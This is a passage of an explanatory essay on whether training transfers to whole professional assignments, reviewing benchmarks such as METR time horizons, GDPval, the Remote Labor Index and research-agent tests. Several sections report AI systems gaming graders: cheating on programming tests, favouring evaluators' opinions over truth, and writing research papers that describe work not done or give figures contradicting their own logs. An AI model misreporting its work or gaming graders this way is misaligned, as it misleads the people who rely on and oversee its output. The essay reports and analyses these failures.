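The effects of training on ungraded qualities provide some indirect evidence of whether skills carry over. In the medical experiment described earlier, training with rubrics that mostly rewarded content made a model's answers more complete but less accurate and much longer, so the improvement didn't extend even to other qualities of the same answers. METR's comparison is more hopeful because Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mostly on code quality, which ordinary tests don't measure, though Anthropic may have trained it on quality directly.

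A better experiment would use work that experts can grade, but at a high price. A researcher could train a model on the parts a program can check, then pay experts to grade the rest without telling them which model did the work. For the billing job, the program would check the invoices and the engineers would judge the boundary. If the boundaries improved too, developers could worry less about leaving them out of the grader.

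The proposal *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025) relies on this kind of transfer. Alignment research is work on making AI systems do what people intend, and its results are often hard for people to evaluate. The idea is to train models to seek the truth so that they can work on questions whose answers their evaluators don't know.

To learn how to answer questions that nobody can check, a model needs enough questions with trustworthy answers to train on. It also has to learn to find out what is true, rather than what its evaluators will accept, and to keep doing so when nobody can check its answers.

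The second requirement is the most likely to fail, because a model that always finds the truth and a model that always predicts the evaluators' opinion give the same answer whenever the evaluators are right. Suppose the evaluators are right about 98 questions in 100. If their opinion is the grade, the first model scores 98 and the second scores 100, so training slightly favours the wrong habit. The scores are reversed if answers are graded against what later turned out to be true.

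The most useful training questions are therefore ones that experts once got wrong and events later settled. Old software projects could supply some, for example about designs that reviewers praised but nobody could maintain five years later. Alignment research may have far fewer, because many of its important questions are still open.

Even if grading is perfect, a model might learn to seek the truth only on questions that seem to have a known answer. Models that learned to cheat on programming tests also misbehaved elsewhere, but the results on easy and hard tasks give some reason to hope that good habits spread too. A model that seeks the truth can still get the answer wrong, so the plan requires research ability as well as honesty.

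### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

Another way to handle untrained work is to learn it on the spot. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) tests this with small interactive games that come without instructions. The player has to work out the controls, rules and goal by trying things. People can solve all the games.

The best score from a leading model was 0.50% around the benchmark's release in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. The foundation measured all three scores in official tests. It uses the 62.7% to compare Astra with other models because that score came from a standard set-up that doesn't depend on the model's maker.

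The foundation also recorded 99.9% for Astra when it used OpenAI's tools for managing context, the text available to a model while it works. OpenAI says Astra has saturated the benchmark. The lower score is the right one for comparing models or measuring progress since March. The higher score is also useful to a company deciding whether to use Astra, since the company would get OpenAI's tools along with the model. The foundation doesn't claim that either result makes Astra a general intelligence.

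The rise is strong evidence that language models can work out unfamiliar rules. It doesn't necessarily show that the ability came from unrelated training, because developers can train models on similar games even when the test games are secret.

The game provides weaker evidence about professional work. A game responds at once to every move, lets the player experiment without hurting anyone, and has a definite goal. In the billing job, the engineer can't try three boundaries on real customers to see which one works, and the manager doesn't yet know what she wants. The habit of testing a guess before relying on it probably does carry over, and it would help an engineer find out how an undocumented part of the old system behaves.

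### Learning that lasts

When a model works out a game's rules, what it learns is held in its context, and its weights don't change. That knowledge is lost at the end of the session unless the model or its software saves notes. Notes take effect immediately, and people can read, correct or delete them.

Changing a model's weights can make a skill permanent, but it risks damaging older ones. Xi and colleagues tested for this by training models in one environment after another. After training in the web shop and then the crafting game, the larger model scored 82.5 in the crafting game, slightly more than a model trained only there (80.9). Its web shop score fell only from 86.5 to 86.3.

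Training on the five environments in sequence gave similar results to training on all of them together, though the models lost more of what they had learned in the household and search environments. So reinforcement learning can add skills to a small model without erasing most of the earlier ones. This addresses one obstacle to learning on the job, but the researchers still supplied hundreds of tasks and a reliable grader for every new skill, while an employee may have only one conversation with an unhappy customer to learn from.

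*SEAL* (2026) combines the two approaches. During training, it adds cues about common kinds of failure, such as changing a record without checking it first. It removes the cues before testing, so any remaining improvement must be in the weights. With only 400 training examples, this raised a Qwen2.5 model's score on an unfamiliar retail benchmark from 16.7% to 26.3%, more than three times the gain from reinforcement learning alone. Each condition had only one run, so the exact size of the advantage is uncertain.

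This method could help a model turn its notes into lasting skills, but developers still design the training run, so it isn't yet the on-the-job learning that Dwarkesh Patel had in mind.

A model learning on the job would also have to take assignments as they came, whereas a developer can choose the order of training tasks, which can affect performance. When Xi and colleagues trained a model in the grid world and then on the search engine, it scored 15.6 points higher in the crafting game than when they reversed the order. They think the first order worked better because it went from easy to hard.

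## How current models perform on whole professional assignments

AI labs have spent heavily on training tasks drawn from professional work. One test of whether this training works is how often recent models get a whole assignment right, which is also what a company wants to know when it hands over a job such as a billing migration.

### Compounding error and time horizons

Small error rates compound over a long assignment, as they do in the month-long projects discussed earlier. If one wrong step ruins the work, a model that gets each of 50 steps right 99% of the time completes the assignment about 61% of the time ($0.99^{50}$). If the model notices and repairs half of its mistakes, its chance of making a ruinous mistake at each step falls to 0.5%.

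| Steps | Repairs no mistakes | Repairs half | Repairs nine in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61% | 78% | 95% |
| 200 | 13% | 37% | 82% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 8% | 61% |

If two models make mistakes at the same rate, one that repairs nine in ten can do 500 steps about as reliably as one that repairs none can do 50. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper in which METR introduced its time horizons, attributes much of models' progress on long tasks to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes.

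METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks and records how long each one takes them. For each model, it then fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way. A horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long a model works. Agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do.

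The 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% one. If ruinous mistakes came at a constant rate, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of

$$12 \times \frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} \approx 3.9 \text{ hours}$$

and would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about ten minutes. METR's curve has a different shape, so its own figures won't match these exactly. It doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, all very short.

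OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes in 2025. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, estimated at 16 hours or more, though METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The earlier doubling time of seven months is out of date. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January 2026 update, calculates that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, or doubling in under four months.

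METR's results also show that compounding error is only part of the explanation. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run were a coin toss, a model would succeed in all six runs METR now gives it on only one task in 64. Most of GPT-5's failures were on tasks it couldn't do, so running it again would not have helped with those.

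Several of METR's warnings matter for the billing job. Its tasks are self-contained, precisely described and can be scored by a program. The people it times are new to the task, like a freelancer starting a contract, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do what an employee who knows the company does in a day. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. It also found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole.

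In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that the gap is growing. He compares METR's trend with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, and finds that models complete far shorter tasks there. He writes that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart implied. Company records are also biased, since staff choose what to give a model and may not try the longest jobs. But those staff know the company's code and plans, and METR's test leaves out that knowledge.

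### Finished work compared with a professional's

OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, compares a model's work with a professional's on the same assignment. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, which cover 44 occupations. One task is to write a report for a police chief on buying new rifles. Other experts compare the two pieces of work without knowing which came from a model. When GDPval was released, Claude Opus 4.1 came close to matching the professionals, according to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*.

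Later results are hard to compare with that one. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 1861 on GDPval-AA v2, over 100 points above Claude Fable 5. These are Elo ratings, as in chess, so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons. They rank models against each other and don't measure how often a client would accept the work. OpenAI now has an internal version with longer projects, called GDPval v2. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than its predecessor, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), but outsiders can't check that figure.

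Models did so well on GDPval partly because the instruction and attached files for each task contain everything the models need. Someone has already found the relevant facts and decided what the report is for, and those two steps are much of the work in the billing job.

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* uses larger projects that clients once paid for. The researchers kept 240 of the 550 projects that 358 Upwork freelancers supplied, in fields including architecture, animation, data analysis and web applications. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the average time was nearly 29 hours. The model gets the client's brief and files. Three evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. Their majority verdicts are quite consistent, with 94.4% agreement.

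The best system completed 2.5% of the projects to this standard in October 2025, and Fable 5 completed 15.8% in July 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in the 10 November ranking, nearly twice the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 (21.3%) and GPT-6 Astra (20.8%), according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026). A client who gave Fable 5.2 every project would still have to inspect all the results and reject more than half of them.

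The index favours models in some ways. It leaves out projects that require conversations with the client or months of follow-up, so every project starts with a complete brief. Some of the gain also came from the set-up. In July the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* described giving each model up to 24 hours, professional software, and a second agent that criticises the work until it finds the work acceptable or the budget runs out. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, a review of the benchmark, says there is not enough information to judge the benchmark's quality.

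The researchers also tried to replace the human evaluators with an automated judge. They adjusted it until it accepted about the same share of four earlier systems' work as the human evaluators had, then used it to evaluate two newer models.

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the judge | Judge's acceptances that people rejected, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% | 65% |
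| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% | 56% |

The last column assumes that the judge accepted everything people accepted, so the true shares may be higher. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model the client needed was crude and untextured. A judge has to open the design file to notice this. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, which is useful for tracking progress. But if a lab used the judge's verdicts to train a model, it would mostly be rewarding finished projects that a client would refuse.

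Among these projects, models were no less successful at the ones that take people longer. They cannot transcribe a piece of music, which a musician can do quickly, but they can make some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. So compounding error does not explain why models fail at this mixture of work, though it explains much of the pattern in coding. In the index's early results, evaluators marked 45.6% of failed projects as poor in quality and 35.7% as incomplete.

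### Assignments in which the model has to find the facts

In January 2026, the training-data company Mercor released APEX-Agents, a benchmark of 480 tasks created by investment-banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers. The model works with a simulated firm's files and software, and has to satisfy a rubric. The best model at the time succeeded on 24% of tasks on the first attempt.

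SemiAnalysis released a harder test of this kind, GDPx, in November. In one assignment, a private-equity fund is buying about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and the facts are spread over roughly 2,000 files. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reports that the best model completed 12% of the work across eleven fields and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. The selection is deliberately hard, since SemiAnalysis chose fields where it expects AI to earn the most and set a default limit of eight hours. Safety filters also lowered some models' scores in biology and cybersecurity.

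*Agents' Last Exam*, which has 122 professional assignments with checkable outcomes, shows more clearly how close failed attempts come to success. On the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first, with an average score of 77.4% but full success on only 45.9% of tasks. If full success means a score of 100%, the model averaged 58% on the tasks it failed. Whether partly finished work is useful depends on what is missing. A billing migration that is 58% complete might save an engineer a week, or it might leave half the customers without invoices.

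Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to gather context and use the same tools as staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, averaging 65% on the rubrics. After the next releases, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. The sample is small, with 11 tasks at one research organisation, but the graders knew what the work was for.

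A model that can complete a task may not complete it every time, which matters when a company does the work only once, as when it migrates its billing. On a test of analysts' questions about real spreadsheets, OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% correctly in all five attempts. ShellBench, which covers personal errands such as paying bills, ran each task three times under identical conditions. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score but succeeded all three times on fewer than half of the tasks, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*.

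### Research with and without a clear measure of success

AI research is a useful comparison because only some of it comes with a score. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its automated researchers had mitigated all ten failures it assigned them. When a failure is defined in advance and someone can measure how often it occurs, an agent can try a remedy, see whether the failure becomes less frequent, and try again, much like the engineer with the failing test.

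Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents less definite tasks. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 investigated research questions from two unpublished papers, and the papers' authors judged the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome. The contrast with Anthropic's ten successes fits the view that models do well where they can measure progress. But two papers is a very small sample, and authors who have already answered a question may be hard to satisfy with a different approach.

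Inc. Russia describes a larger test by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. Ten specialists from US national laboratories supplied 15 open problems in subjects such as plasma physics and materials science, and nine AI systems wrote a paper on each. None of the 135 papers met all the specialists' conditions. About 114 failed a check on scientific honesty, mostly because the model described work it had not done. Some gave figures that contradicted the model's own logs. These failures look like the apparent-success seeking that Greenblatt described, on work that few people can check. Longer runs didn't help. DeepSeek V4 Pro spent an average of 19.5 hours per problem and did badly, while GPT-6 Astra did best with a median of 1.3 hours.

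Astra was also the judge, which makes its first place suspect. Human scientists agreed with its verdicts on research direction in every case they reviewed, but with its verdicts on scientific quality only about two-thirds of the time. The finding about honesty is probably more reliable than the ranking, because a reader can check a paper's claims against the log of what the model did.

The laboratories' figures on their own research include tasks that agents completed with human help. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had built an automated research intern, a system that does well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction. Over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully still needed human intervention. A company can use such an agent profitably if it has someone who can tell when to step in, but for the billing job that person would be the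 senior engineer the company hoped to replace.

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the commentator Zvi, reports that METR has since estimated that AI makes Anthropic's AI research about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to three times as fast. If Claude had removed 26% of the work and left the rest unchanged, research would be only 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). METR's estimate therefore implies that Claude also speeds up a good deal of the work that people lead. Neither estimate measures the quality of the research.

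### Output in companies

In a study of 802 software developers, He and colleagues found that merged work per person roughly doubled. Merged work has passed whatever review the company requires, so it is better evidence than the amount of code a model writes. It can still include changes that a careful maintainer would reject, like those in METR's blind review.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads.

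A gap of this size doesn't require the extra code to be bad. Suppose writing code had been 36% of the work behind a release, and AI made it 2.8 times as fast while design, review and testing took as long as before. A release would then take

$$0.64 + \frac{0.36}{2.8} \approx 0.77$$

of the original time, so a team could release software 1.3 times as often. That is a 30% rise, and every line of the new code could be excellent. The same figures would also appear if developers wrote much more code, threw a lot of it away, and spent the time they had saved repairing the rest. The lack of extra downloads suggests that the new releases were not in much greater demand, though people may also be slow to find new software.

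Companies now report using models for large software migrations. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the models helped its engineers complete migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. This is the closest reported case to the billing job, but it comes from the company that sells the models, and the engineers were still there to choose what to migrate and check the outcome.

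### Four explanations for the gaps

Weak graders could explain why models score high but do poor work. According to Scale Labs, Claude Opus 5 had passed 99.4% of the revised SWE-Bench Pro, which grades coding with tests, by October 2026. The best result on the Remote Labor Index at that time was 21.25%, and Welingelichte Kringen lists programming among the kinds of project there that often go wrong. If tests captured what clients want from software, models that pass nearly all of them would be unlikely to fail often on whole projects. Weak graders may also have shaped the models in training. Zvi writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. His evidence is mostly users' impressions, but the complaint is what one would expect if developers trained the model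 against judges that accept work a client would refuse. The Remote Labor Index's automated judge often accepted such work.

Others attribute the failures to missing context. Models that nearly matched professionals on GDPval were given all the information they needed, while scores were much lower on GDPx, where they had to search for it. The two tests also differ in length and difficulty, so the difference in scores may not be due to context alone. A model can sometimes ask for missing information, and HiL-Bench, another Scale Labs test, measures whether it notices that something is missing and asks a useful question. Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 leads with about 80%, and GPT-6 Astra scores 65%. But missing context explains little on the Remote Labor Index, where a human freelancer had completed the same project from the brief and files. Most of the failed work there was amateurish or unfinished.

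Slow adoption can affect only the figures from companies. A firm may not yet have changed how it plans releases, or may give models only small jobs, so its output may understate what the models can do. Slow adoption can't explain a rejected research paper or a 12% score on GDPx, because the people who ran those tests gave the models the whole job.

Human review could hold back output even if the models' work were good, because changes wait longer when the same number of reviewers has more code to read. Part of OpenAI's intervention figure might also reflect caution, with people stepping in when the agent would have managed. An experiment could test this by letting a random share of the work go without human review or intervention, then having experts grade all the results without knowing which share they came from. If the unreviewed work were equally good, review would be the bottleneck,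 but if it were worse, the reviewers would be doing part of the job. OpenAI's and Anthropic's published figures don't come from such an experiment.

None of these studies can establish what role training played, because laboratories do not publish which tasks they trained on. Fable 5.2 more than doubled Fable 5.1's score on the Remote Labor Index within about ten weeks. If Anthropic had added thousands of similar freelance projects with careful human grading, the rise would be strong support for training on the intended task. But a general improvement in the model or a larger budget for each project could also explain it. The zeros in law on GDPx could also have different causes. The models may have had little practice at legal assignments, or a great deal of practice with graders that missed what lawyers care about. If laboratories listed their training tasks by profession, outside researchers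 could compare a model's gains in the professions it trained on with its gains in the others, as Xi and colleagues did with small models and five environments.
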